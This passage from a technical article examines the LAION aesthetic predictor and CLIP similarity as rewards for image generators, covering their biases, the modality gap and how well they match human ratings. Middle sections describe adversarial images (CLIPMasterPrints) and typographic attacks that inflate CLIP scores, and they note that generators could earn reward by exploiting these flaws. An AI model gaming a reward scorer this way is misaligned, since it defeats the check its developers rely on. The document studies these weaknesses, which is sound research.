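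The effects on real photos are small. A shift of 0.03 points hardly matters for filtering, but a shift of 0.2 might, because raising LAION's minimum score from 6.25 to 6.5 removes about four-fifths of the images. The test changes lightness but not hair or facial features, so it measures sensitivity to skin lightness, not race. Xu found no reliable differences in the LAION predictor's scores across FairFace's seven population groups, but had only 30 photos per group.

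In a second attempt, on body shape, Xu stretched and squeezed the torsos of generated figures. The score dropped in both directions, but it correlated with the amount of distortion in the picture (−0.40) and had almost no correlation with the measured width of the body (0.004), so the drop was not good evidence of a preference about body shape.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited more complex facial features. They took 100 celebrity portraits and used a neural network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features, such as "smiling" or "young", producing 16,000 images. For the LAION predictor, the strongest correlations between the edit and the score were:

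- blond hair, 0.37
- pointy nose, 0.35
- earrings, 0.34
- arched eyebrows, 0.32
- moustache, −0.31

Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in this list. By contrast, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with four of the five learned preference models they tested, reaching 0.64 for PickScore. It isn't among the LAION predictor's top five, so its correlation there is at most about 0.31 in either direction. The list may still show a weak pattern, since earrings and arched eyebrows raise the score and a moustache lowers it, as the caption data would suggest. But these images are synthetic, and a network trained on celebrity photos may change makeup or lighting when it adds earrings, so the problem Xu found with generated faces could apply here too.

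The image-tool company Krea had complained about this tendency the year before. In a statement quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea calls the LAION predictor highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. It accepts that such scorers help to remove bad images, but argues that using them to select good ones builds their biases into the generator. The quoted passage gives no measurements, and Krea had a product to promote. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement presents the two companies' jointly developed generator as a solution to the oversaturated "AI look". The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* reports the launch message of 31 July 2025.

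The point about women agrees with the caption data. The points about blur and brightness have not been tested directly. Xu blurred whole pictures, including faces, which is different from the soft background of a portrait taken with an expensive lens. Bright photos could score higher than dark ones on average even though brightening a given photo lowers its score.

### Does the score measure photorealism?

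Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score would be better described as "a measure of photorealism", and suspect that the many photographs in the training data are the cause. Xu cites this as independent support for the fidelity reading. The museum data don't fit that description well. A measure of photorealism should put photographs first, but 8 percent of the images in the Photographs department reached 6, compared with 21 percent in European Paintings. Among the 177 images at 6.5 or more, woodblock prints outnumber photographs by four to one, and on WikiArt the Impressionists have a slightly higher median than the Realists. Many of the museum's photographs are old, and fading or a lack of colour may lower their scores, but that would also suggest that the score depends on something other than realism. The high-scoring works are more consistently pictures of a recognisable place or person.

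The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the LAION predictor gives disproportionately high scores to AI-generated images, anime and casual snapshots. Baidu also compared the predictor's scores with human ratings on ERIA-1K, a set of 1,000 images of which about 49 percent are photographs, 23 percent illustrations or anime, and 11 percent posters and other graphic design.

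| Scorer | Spearman correlation (ranks) | Pearson correlation (values) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The Pearson correlation indicates how closely the scores and ratings fit a straight line. The LAION predictor agrees only weakly with these raters by either measure.

The raters had backgrounds in fine art, design and photography, many of them at Chinese art schools, and had to pass a test of aesthetic judgment first. Baidu's own model has an advantage on this benchmark because it was trained on labels collected by the same tournament method. The LAION predictor learned from different people's ratings. In the test by Hentschel and colleagues, where all the photos came from one contest site, a linear model reached a rank correlation of 0.683. The networks and fitting differed, so the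 two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a fall from about 0.7 to 0.3 is to be expected when both the raters and the kinds of image change.

The evidence about anime and snapshots is weaker. Baidu picked a small set of images to expose each scorer's biases and showed where each image's score fell in the distribution for Baidu's internal dataset. One anime picture and two snapshots scored high on the LAION predictor. These hand-picked examples show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

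Differences between the image pools explain much of the conflict. In the art collections, abstract paintings and photographed objects scored low, and there was no separate category for anime or snapshots. Baidu's comparison was with professional photographs. Anime and snapshots usually show recognisable people and places, so they could easily score above an abstract painting or a picture of a pot, and still score higher than Baidu's raters thought they deserved. WikiArt's illustrations are the closest match to anime in the art data, and their median of 5.36 is low for WikiArt, though turn-of-the-century book illustration may have little in common with anime. None of these studies scored the same scenes as photographs, paintings and anime, which would be a direct test.

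Baidu explains the high anime scores by saying that the predictor's training data came from communities that make AI-generated content. Only about a third of version 2's images came from such communities, and most of the others are AVA photographs. LAION trained version 1 on generated images alone, so Baidu's description would be correct if it tested that version. In either case, the description wouldn't explain the high scores for snapshots, because those are photographs.

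The opposite explanation, based on the share of photographs, has a similar weakness, because w depends on which images got high ratings and which got low ones. A dataset can consist mostly of photographs without the photographs getting the highest ratings. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the predictor's annotations are mostly artworks.

### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

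Some users want a picture that breaks the usual rules, such as a grainy photo, clashing colours or a frightened face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that scorers penalise such images even when the prompt asks for them. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to request two to four qualities that rating guidelines call bad, such as poor lighting or low detail. Generators then made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The scorers received both images with the rewritten caption, and the correct choice was the image that followed that caption better. The same language model decided which image was correct, and its decisions agreed well with those of human judges.

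HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, chose correctly in only 38 percent of cases, worse than guessing. HPSv2.1 was correct in 57 percent, ImageReward in 76 percent and PickScore in 85 percent. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, was correct in 91 percent. Guo and colleagues say the learned preference models perform very poorly, which is fair for the HPS models but exaggerated for PickScore. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are built on CLIP networks, so their lower results suggest that preference training weakened an ability CLIP already had.

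Guo and colleagues found the same bias with real photographs. They collected 2,928 AVA pictures with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects, and generated a clean image of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean images 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompts asked for the effects. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished generated images often get 10 or more.

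Guo and colleagues accept that a generator should please most people by default, but object when this default overrides an explicit request. In their tests, a version of the FLUX generator tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity failed to move towards the requested effects for about 64 percent of the prompts.

That comparison didn't include the LAION predictor. The predictor never receives the prompt, though, so it gives a blurred photo the same score whether or not the user asked for blur. In Xu's test, blur lowered the scores of real faces by about 0.4 points, and an image would lose those points even if the user wanted the blur. A second score that depends on the prompt could offset the loss, but only if it had enough weight.

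### Resemblance to what the raters liked

These results support, at most, the claim that the aesthetic score measures how closely an image resembles pictures that particular people liked, as far as CLIP represents the resemblance. LAION fitted w to ratings from photo contests and AI enthusiasts, so any feature that distinguished the raters' favourites can raise the score, even if it wasn't why they liked those pictures. For instance, if contest photographers tended to take their best photos of mountains and city streets, a mediocre street scene would get a higher score because of its subject.

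This account allows for high scores in styles as different as a Hokusai print, a Cortès street scene and an anime portrait, because the raters' favourites included both photographs and generated art. It also explains why a picture can score badly without being flawed. An abstract painting is unlike most of what the raters were shown and liked. A score of 4.9 reflects that difference, and the ratings don't establish whether the painting is good.

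## How CLIP similarity scores an image against a prompt, and what it misses

Unlike the aesthetic predictor, CLIP similarity takes the prompt into account. It works well for checking whether an image contains the things in the prompt, but much worse for checking how those things relate to one another. The image that would score highest is also very unlike any ordinary image. CLIP's published weights haven't changed since OpenAI released them, so tests from 2022 still apply to the scorer people use as a reward today.

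### From cosine to CLIPScore

The cosine between the embeddings of an image and its prompt may not reflect the whole prompt. CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), including two that mark the start and the end. Software usually cuts longer prompts to fit, so anything after the first 50 or 60 words has no effect on the score.

*CLIPScore* rescales the cosine. With e for the image's embedding and p for the prompt's, the formula is

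CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(e, p), 0)

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023), for example, reports a cosine of 0.32 between the *Mona Lisa* and a text that gives its title and painter. The CLIPScore for that pair is 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.80. When the text instead gives the title and painter of *The Last Supper*, the *Mona Lisa* has a cosine of 0.16 and a CLIPScore of 0.40.

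The rescaling makes scores easier to read without changing the order of positive scores. In the CLIPScore paper's data, cosines ran from about 0 to about 0.4 and were never negative, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over roughly 0 to 1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the range as 0 to 2.5, which is mathematically correct, but a score near 2.5 would need a cosine near 1. The factor of 2.5 suits ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP network than the one behind the aesthetic predictor, and the CLIPScore paper notes that other networks may produce a different range. Some software multiplies the cosine by 100 instead. Two published CLIPScores are therefore comparable only if they use the same network and scale.

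### What the original tests covered

CLIPScore was designed to grade computer-written captions for existing images. On about 17,000 expert ratings of how well a caption described a photo, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.512. The best competing metric reached 0.501 and used human-written captions for comparison, which CLIPScore doesn't need. Further tests measured how often CLIPScore gave the better of two captions for the same image a higher score, where guessing would be right half the time.

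| Captions compared | CLIPScore picked the better one |
|---|---|
| Two human captions, one of them wrong | 99.3% |
| A true caption and a copy with one noun phrase swapped | 87.2% |
| Two machine captions for a photo never posted online | 86% |
| Two machine captions for a news photo | about 65% |
| Two machine comments meant to be engaging | 57% |
| Two correct human captions | 56.5% |

CLIPScore did well where the answer depended on which objects the picture shows. It came fairly close to people, who agreed with one another about 92 percent of the time on a task similar to the swapped nouns and 93 percent of the time on the unposted photos. It did poorly on news photos, where the right caption often depends on facts that aren't visible, such as which charity had organised a house tour. It still matched black-and-white news photos to earlier dates and recognised Muhammad Ali.

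CLIP similarity also reflects style, since it did better than the learned preference models in Guo and colleagues' test of prompts that ask for flaws such as poor lighting. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to whether an image matches the prompt's main objects, kind of scene and overall style.

But every test in the table compares captions for a fixed image, whereas a reward is used to compare images for a fixed prompt. A good result on the first task doesn't guarantee one on the second, so agreement with people about generated images needs to be tested separately. A modern generator's images for one prompt also tend to share the main objects, so choosing among them may be more like the last row of the table than the first. The last row is hard for other measures too, and the best of them reached 65.4 percent.

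### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

A perfect match would have a cosine of 1, yet the *Mona Lisa* and its own title reach only 0.32. This is typical. Freiberger and colleagues paired ten famous paintings with their titles, and the matching pairs scored between 0.27 and 0.33. Part of the reason is that CLIP's training loss depends only on the differences between cosines. For an image whose true caption has the cosine c_true, the loss is

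loss = −log [ exp(c_true/τ) / Σ exp(c_j/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ, called the temperature, ended up at 1/100 in CLIP. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption.

Suppose the true caption has a cosine of 0.30 and the other 32,767 all have 0.15. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by τ gives 15, and exp(15) is about 3.3 million, so the true caption gets 3.3 million times the weight of any single false one and a probability of 99 percent. Adding 0.6 to every cosine would not change that probability. Once a true caption is ahead by 0.15, raising its cosine towards 1 would barely reduce the training loss.

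The other part of the reason is that CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, which is called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it on 5,000 captioned photos from COCO, a standard collection. The average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius 1. Within each region the embeddings crowd together. In vectors taken from CLIP's final layers, two random photos had an average cosine of 0.47, and two random captions 0.51. Both figures are higher than the cosine between a typical photo and its own caption.

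It is possible to work out how much of the shortfall the gap accounts for. For vectors of length one,

|e − p|² = 2 − 2 cos(e, p)

The average squared distance between image embeddings and their caption embeddings is at least the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding, which is 0.82², or about 0.67. The average cosine of matching pairs is therefore at most 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66. If matching pairs average about 0.3, the distance between the two averages accounts for roughly half of the shortfall from 1, and the scatter of individual pairs accounts for the rest.

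Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues observed that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and that two such networks start with different cones. They then trained two small CLIP models on COCO. In the one with ordinary random weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they closed the gap almost completely before training, and it grew to 0.75. The initial gap therefore affects the final one, but training creates a gap even when there is almost none at the start. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated training with the suspected causes removed, still found a gap, and attributed it to the contrastive loss itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several other possible causes, including too little training and mismatched pairs in the data.

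The gap persists, which matters more to anyone using the score as a reward. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as pronounced in many models of this kind. *Decipher the Modality Gap* reports that two studies tried to close it after training and found that performance on other tasks may get worse. When Liang and colleagues moved the embeddings to change the gap, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on four of five image tasks and by 2.4 points on the other, and accuracy on some of the tasks was highest with a wider gap.

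The gap does little harm when people only rank ordinary images, because it lowers all the images' scores by a similar amount. It becomes a problem when an optimiser keeps pushing the score up.

### Where the highest score lies

Rearranging the distance formula gives the score for a fixed prompt:

cos(e, p) = 1 − |e − p|²/2

The score rises as the image's embedding, e, gets closer to the prompt's embedding, p, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when e = p. Each prompt therefore sets a different target, whereas the aesthetic score uses the same target direction, w, for every image. All of the prompt targets lie in the region of the embedding space that texts occupy, and the embeddings of ordinary images lie outside it.

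A good photo and its caption normally have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees between their embeddings. As the angle shrinks, the score rises at a rate equal to the angle's sine, which is 0.95 at 73 degrees and at most 1. The score is therefore still rising at almost its maximum rate when an image matches its prompt as well as a good photo matches its caption, and nothing in the formula stops an optimiser from pushing it higher.

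An optimiser can raise the score by making the image show the prompt more clearly, or by moving the image's embedding towards the text embeddings in ways unrelated to what people see. The original CLIPScore tests can't separate these effects at high scores, because their cosines rarely went above 0.4. If a tuned generator's average is well above that, its images score in a range that those tests didn't check against human judgment.

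### One image for many prompts

Freiberger and colleagues found that some arrangements of pixels can get much closer to a text vector, which this derivation doesn't show. They searched for images that would each score well with all ten painting titles, by repeatedly raising the lowest of the ten cosines. They call these images CLIPMasterPrints.

Freiberger and colleagues used three kinds of search to find images that CLIP scores highly. The first started from random pixels and used CLIP's weights to calculate which changes would raise the score. The second also used the weights, but started from an existing image and changed no color value by more than 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The third used only the scores. An evolutionary algorithm generated compressed images, Stable Diffusion's decoder turned them into pixels, and the algorithm made new compressed images from the best-scoring ones. The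 researchers repeated all three searches with 25 of the 1,000 class labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and counted how many real photos of each class scored lower than the artificial image.

| Image | Cosine with the ten titles | Photos outscored, 25 targeted labels | Photos outscored, 975 other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching painting | 0.27–0.33 | – | – |
| Search from random pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 87.3% |
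| Search from an existing image | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Search by scores alone | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 74.0% |

The image from random pixels is unrecognisable, yet its cosine similarity to "The Starry Night" is 0.54, almost twice that of Van Gogh's painting. The image had to match ten titles, so one made for a single title could score at least as high. Scores are also high for labels that the search never used. Freiberger and colleagues think this happens because many of the labels are related in meaning. When they targeted half of the terms for dogs or vegetables, the other half scored nearly as high.

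The existing image looks much the same after the search, apart from some odd patterns. But the cosine similarity between its embeddings before and after is only 0.29, lower than the average Liang and colleagues found for two unrelated photos, though they used a different CLIP network. Small changes to the pixels moved its embedding out of the region where photos lie.

The evolutionary search was the weakest of the three, but it is the most relevant to generators because it needed no access to model weights and its images came from a decoder that many generators use. It shows that the decoder can produce such pictures, but doesn't prove that tuning a generator will lead to them, since the generator's denoising network restricts the images further.

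To test whether the modality gap is responsible, Freiberger and colleagues moved the image and text embeddings towards each other, roughly halving the gap. This cut the share of photos that the random-pixel image outscored from 99.9 percent to 3.2 percent. But a new search against the altered model produced an image that outscored 63 percent of the photos. The 63 percent figure is the relevant one for tuning, because a tuning run keeps searching against its scorer. SigLIP, the newer network behind the V2.5 aesthetic predictor, also gave similar images higher scores than it gave real photos.

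### Words written in the picture

A much simpler way to mislead CLIP is to add text to the image. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) traced this weakness to individual neurons, the units that make up a network. Some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's summary of the work describes one that responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". Adding that string to a photo of a dog made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. The Decoder reported that CLIP also labeled an apple an iPod when the apple had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it.

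OpenAI calls these typographic attacks. They work because CLIP is good at recognising text in images, which it probably learned because this helps it match images with their captions in training. Web images include book covers, posters and product labels, and the words in them often appear in the caption too, so recognising those words is an easy way to find the matching pair.

The researchers tested one of the smaller CLIP networks on choosing the label that best fitted a given image. A reward is instead used to compare how well different images fit a given prompt, but CLIP's response to writing in an image should raise that score too. A generator could then earn reward for a picture with the prompt written in it.

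### Same words, different picture

CLIP is also weak at representing how the words in a sentence relate to each other. In training, it had to pick each image's caption out of 32,768. If the image shows a horse in a field, the other captions might describe a wedding, a used car and a bowl of soup, so the word "horse" is enough to identify the right one. A batch would almost never contain both "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so training does little to make the networks encode who is eating what. It also does little to make them encode which object is red and which is blue, whether there are three cups or four, or whether the lamp is left or right of the bed.

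Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) make this argument and test it in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A bag of words is a text's words without their order. They first shuffled the words of every caption in two standard sets of captioned photos, COCO and Flickr30k, and checked how often CLIP still ranked a correct caption first. The share fell from 50 to 34 percent on COCO and from 78 to 59 percent on Flickr30k. CLIP lost a third of its correct answers on COCO and a quarter on Flickr30k, which is too much to call marginal, as the paper does. But even with the words shuffled, CLIP still found the right caption among thousands in most of the cases where it had before.

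The paper's main tests check whether CLIP scores an image higher against its correct caption than against altered ones. The relation test swaps the two nouns in a caption such as "the dog is behind the tree". The attribute test swaps the adjectives, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". The two order tests compare the correct caption with four scrambled versions. The last column gives results for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained for the paper.

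| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations (23,937 cases) | 50% | 59% | 80% |
| Attributes (28,748 cases) | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

The 59 percent accuracy for relations (63 percent in the paper's main text) makes CLIP look better than it is, because it gives rare relations as much weight as common ones. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up almost two thirds of the cases, and CLIP got 49 percent of each right, no better than chance. Weighted by the number of cases, its accuracy across all the spatial relations is about 50 percent.

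*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test that is also closer to what a reward does. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One item's captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the text test if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image test if it picks the right image for both captions. It must pass both tests for the group score.

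| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL, best group score of the models | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

The image test, like the reward, involves choosing between pictures for a given prompt, and CLIP did worse than random on it. The geometry of the embeddings may explain why. A model with image embeddings e₁ and e₂ and caption embeddings p₁ and p₂ passes if p₁·(e₁ − e₂) is positive and p₂·(e₁ − e₂) is negative. If two captions with the same words get nearly the same embedding, the two products nearly always have the same sign, so the same image scores higher for both captions. Random scores pass a quarter of the time because their signs are independent.

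Winoground tests more than sensitivity to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5 percent of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5 percent contain unusual wording. Even with all of those items removed, CLIP couldn't come near the human score, because it failed the image test on almost nine items in ten.

The weakness may also affect the generator. Some generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, encode the prompt with a CLIP text network, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect this is why these generators have trouble with relations. If so, the generator and the CLIP scorer that rewards it would have trouble telling the same prompts apart.

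### Retraining, newer models and the limits of one number

If the weakness comes from easy batches, harder ones should help. To make NegCLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues continued CLIP's training on COCO. They added an altered copy of each caption, for instance with its nouns swapped, and paired each image with a very similar image. The scores in the table rose sharply, and NegCLIP stayed about as good as CLIP at naming objects. A control model retrained without these additions reached only 64 percent on relations.

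NegCLIP's accuracy on "wearing" rose from 47 to 99 percent, but a model can reject "the shirt is wearing the man" without using the image. Accuracy on left and right, where both orders are equally plausible, stayed at 50 percent. This suggests that much of the improvement came from learning which sentences are plausible rather than comparing them with the image. The improvement on attributes, where implausible captions are also common, was only nine points.

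BLIP, a later model that also learned from image-text pairs, did better than CLIP on attributes, at 88 percent, but matched CLIP's 59 percent on relations. Several of the models in Winoground process the image and text together instead of just comparing two finished embeddings as CLIP does, but none of these models beat random scores on the image or group test.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes CLIP's bag-of-words behavior to the comparison between image and text. On that view, swapping "red" and "blue" in a caption changes its embedding, and swapping the colors in an image changes the image's embedding, but the two changes don't match. Fixing this might require only a better way of matching the two embeddings, not new networks. That fix would not help with details that neither embedding contains.

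A cosine can in principle separate any two prompts if the text network gives them different enough vectors. But it reduces the whole prompt to one total, so a strong match on one part of the prompt can hide the absence of another. In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers, which stand for "cat", "hat" and everything else. The prompt "a cat in a hat" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). A picture of a cat in a hat, with an ordinary background, has (0.3, 0.2, 0.93) and a cosine of 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. A close-up of a cat without a hat has (0.5, 0, 0.87) and a cosine of 0.40, so it scores higher even though it leaves out the hat the user asked for.

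## How well the scores match human ratings of ordinary generated images

Most of the tests so far used photographs, paintings or captions, but tuning applies a score to generated images. Several research groups have compared both scores with people's judgments of generated images, nearly all from generators not tuned on either score. The aesthetic score ranks generators of different quality fairly well, but often does little better than chance at choosing between two similar images. CLIP similarity predicts people's preferences less well, but is somewhat useful for checking whether an image matches its prompt.

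### Two ways to measure agreement

The first measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order people put things in with the order a score puts them in. If n things are ranked and d is the difference between a thing's two ranks, then (without ties)

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Unrelated orders give about 0 and opposite orders give −1. In a small test in *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated images for 100 user prompts with six generators, picked each generator's best of ten images for every prompt, and ranked the six picks. They also averaged each generator's CLIP similarity over 1,000 images.

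| Generator | Rank by people | Rank by CLIP similarity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| CogView2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 14, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14)/(6 × 35) = 0.60.

The other common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the score favours the item people preferred. Random guessing gets 50 percent. The six generators form 15 pairs, and CLIP similarity orders 11 of them correctly, or 73 percent, so a correlation of 0.60 here means that about one pair in four is wrong. Three of the four mistakes involve Stable Diffusion 1.4, and with so few generators, leaving one out could change the result a lot.

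### How far people agree with each other

The aesthetic score and CLIP similarity do not vary with the viewer, so when people disagree about which of two images is better, neither score can match everyone's preference.

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the left image. A perfect score would choose the left image and match 80 percent of individual choices. Two people picked at random would agree less often than that. Both choose left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and both choose right with probability 0.2 × 0.2, which makes 68 percent in total. In general, if a share p of people prefer the more popular image,

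- two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²
- the best possible score has an accuracy of p.

The highest accuracy a fixed score can reach can therefore exceed the rate at which two people agree. If two people agree on a share a of the pairs, this ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. It equals a if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and it reaches the upper value if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 65.3 percent of the time, so the ceiling for matching such annotators' choices is between about 65 and 78 percent.

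Some of the disagreement is due to carelessness or unclear questions rather than taste. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked crowd workers to rate on a five-point scale how well images matched their captions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With ordinary labels for the five points, alpha was only 0.07. More specific wording raised it to 0.26, and a group of workers with a proven record reached 0.44. In the main study, alpha was 0.48 for everyday captions from COCO but only 0.19 for DrawBench, a set of prompts designed to be difficult for image generators.

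Other disagreement arises because people want different things from an image. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people wrote their own prompts and chose between pairs of images. Friends and colleagues of the researchers judged the same pairs and scored 68.0 percent at predicting the users' choices, where random guessing would score 56.8 percent. The researchers note that these judges didn't know what the users had in mind. PickScore, a model the team trained on the choices of more than 4,000 users, scored 70.5 percent.

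How much people agree on which image is better also depends on the images. For the dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2), Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had ten annotators rank images from nine generators for each of 400 test prompts. On average, two annotators agreed on 78.1 percent of image pairs, but agreement varied widely with the generators compared.

| Generators compared | Two annotators agree | Ceiling for individual choices |
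|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% | 93–96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DALL·E 2 | 66.0% | 66–78% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4 | 65.2% | 65–78% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% | 62–75% |

The last column comes from the formula above. Nearly everyone could see that images from the small public version of GLIDE were worse, but people often disagreed when two generators were about equally good. Some of this disagreement reflects lasting personal taste, and some is close to arbitrary. Telling the two apart would require showing the same people the same pairs again later. A score that ignores who is looking cannot predict either kind.

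### Choosing between two images for one prompt

The papers that introduced ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all used the aesthetic score and CLIP similarity as baselines.

| Test set | Human choices | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity | Chance | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 6,399 (466 prompts) | 57.4% | 54.8% | 50% | 65.3%, two annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic | 500 (500 prompts) | 56.8% | 60.8% | 56.8% | 68.0%, outside judges and the user |
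| HPD v2 (for HPSv2) | 153,000 (400 prompts) | 76.8% | 65.1% | 50% | 78.1%, two annotators; 85.0%, one annotator and the average |

On the ImageReward test, the aesthetic score beat chance by about 7 points and CLIP similarity by about 5. The ceiling is 65 to 78 percent, or 15 to 28 points above chance, so the aesthetic score achieved between a quarter and a half of the possible improvement, and CLIP similarity between a sixth and a third. These shares are rough because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than most did. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a larger CLIP network did slightly better on this test, at 57.1 percent.

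Pick-a-Pic's chance level is 56.8 percent because users could call a pair a tie. A scorer earned one point for matching the user's answer and half a point if only one of them said "tie", so calling every pair a tie would score above 50 percent. The aesthetic score did no better than chance. CLIP similarity did 4 points better, but with only 500 examples, much of that lead could be luck.

The aesthetic score does much better on HPD v2, at 76.8 percent, than on the other datasets. One explanation is that HPD v2 includes much weaker generators and real photographs, so many of its pairs have an obvious winner. Xu and colleagues used only images from Stable Diffusion, and most of Kirstain and colleagues' generators were versions of it. HPD v2's annotators were also told to prefer a clearly more appealing image to a distorted or blurry one, even if the worse-looking image fitted the prompt better.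 This favours the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, over CLIP similarity.

The human accuracy to compare with the aesthetic score's 76.8 percent is probably 85.0 percent rather than 78.1. Wu and colleagues' published accuracies for HPSv2 on each pair of generators are all multiples of a quarter of a percent, apart from rounding, as they would be if each of 400 prompts had a single correct answer. They therefore apparently combined the ten annotators' rankings into one before testing the scorers. Combining the rankings removes much of the individual taste, and a single annotator agreed with the combined ranking 85.0 percent of the time. The aesthetic score was therefore probably about 8 points less accurate than a typical annotator, rather than about 1 point.

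Two benchmarks from 2025 still include both scores. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected HPDv3, a dataset that includes high-quality photographs and images from newer generators such as FLUX. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) used three images per prompt, ranked by preference, and tested every pair.

| Test | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity | Best scorer trained on preferences |
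|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 59.9% | 48.6% | 76.9% (HPSv3) |
| Three images, average of all pairs | 68.2% | 60.3% | 79.0% (PickScore) |
| Middle image against least preferred | 50.9% | 64.3% | 74.8% (PickScore) |
| Most preferred against middle image | 77.8% | 52.8% | 75.4% (PickScore) |
| Most preferred against least preferred | 75.8% | 63.8% | 86.9% (PickScore) |

On HPDv3, CLIP similarity predicted people's choices no better than chance. This may be because newer generators usually include the main things the prompt asks for, so people choose on other grounds. The aesthetic score's accuracy fell from 76.8 percent on HPD v2 to 59.9 percent on HPDv3. Harder pairs explain part of this drop, since older preference models also did worse on HPDv3, with HPSv2 falling from 83.3 to 65.3 percent.

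Even 59.9 percent may overstate how well the aesthetic predictor matches human preferences, because Ma and colleagues chose their photographs by taking the top tenth of each category by aesthetic score. This gave the predictor an advantage whenever people preferred one of those photographs to a generated image. HPSv3 also had an advantage, since it was trained on the same collection.

For the three images, the aesthetic score was at chance on the lower pair but beat PickScore on the upper one, while CLIP similarity did better on the lower pair. Each score's average accuracy therefore depends heavily on which kinds of pairs a benchmark contains.

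### Ranking generators

Comparing generators is easier than comparing single images, because averaging over many images removes much of the random error. Ma and colleagues generated images for 12,000 prompts with 11 generators and compared each scorer's ranking of the generators with human rankings.

| Scorer | Spearman correlation | Pairs of generators in the right order, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
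| CLIP similarity | 0.30 | 32 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.76 | 44 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 45 |
| PickScore | 0.81 | 45 |
| HPSv2 | 0.87 | 48 or 49 |
| HPSv3 | 0.94 | 50 |

The last column is calculated from Kendall's tau, another rank correlation in the paper, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Guessing would put about half of the 55 pairs in the right order.

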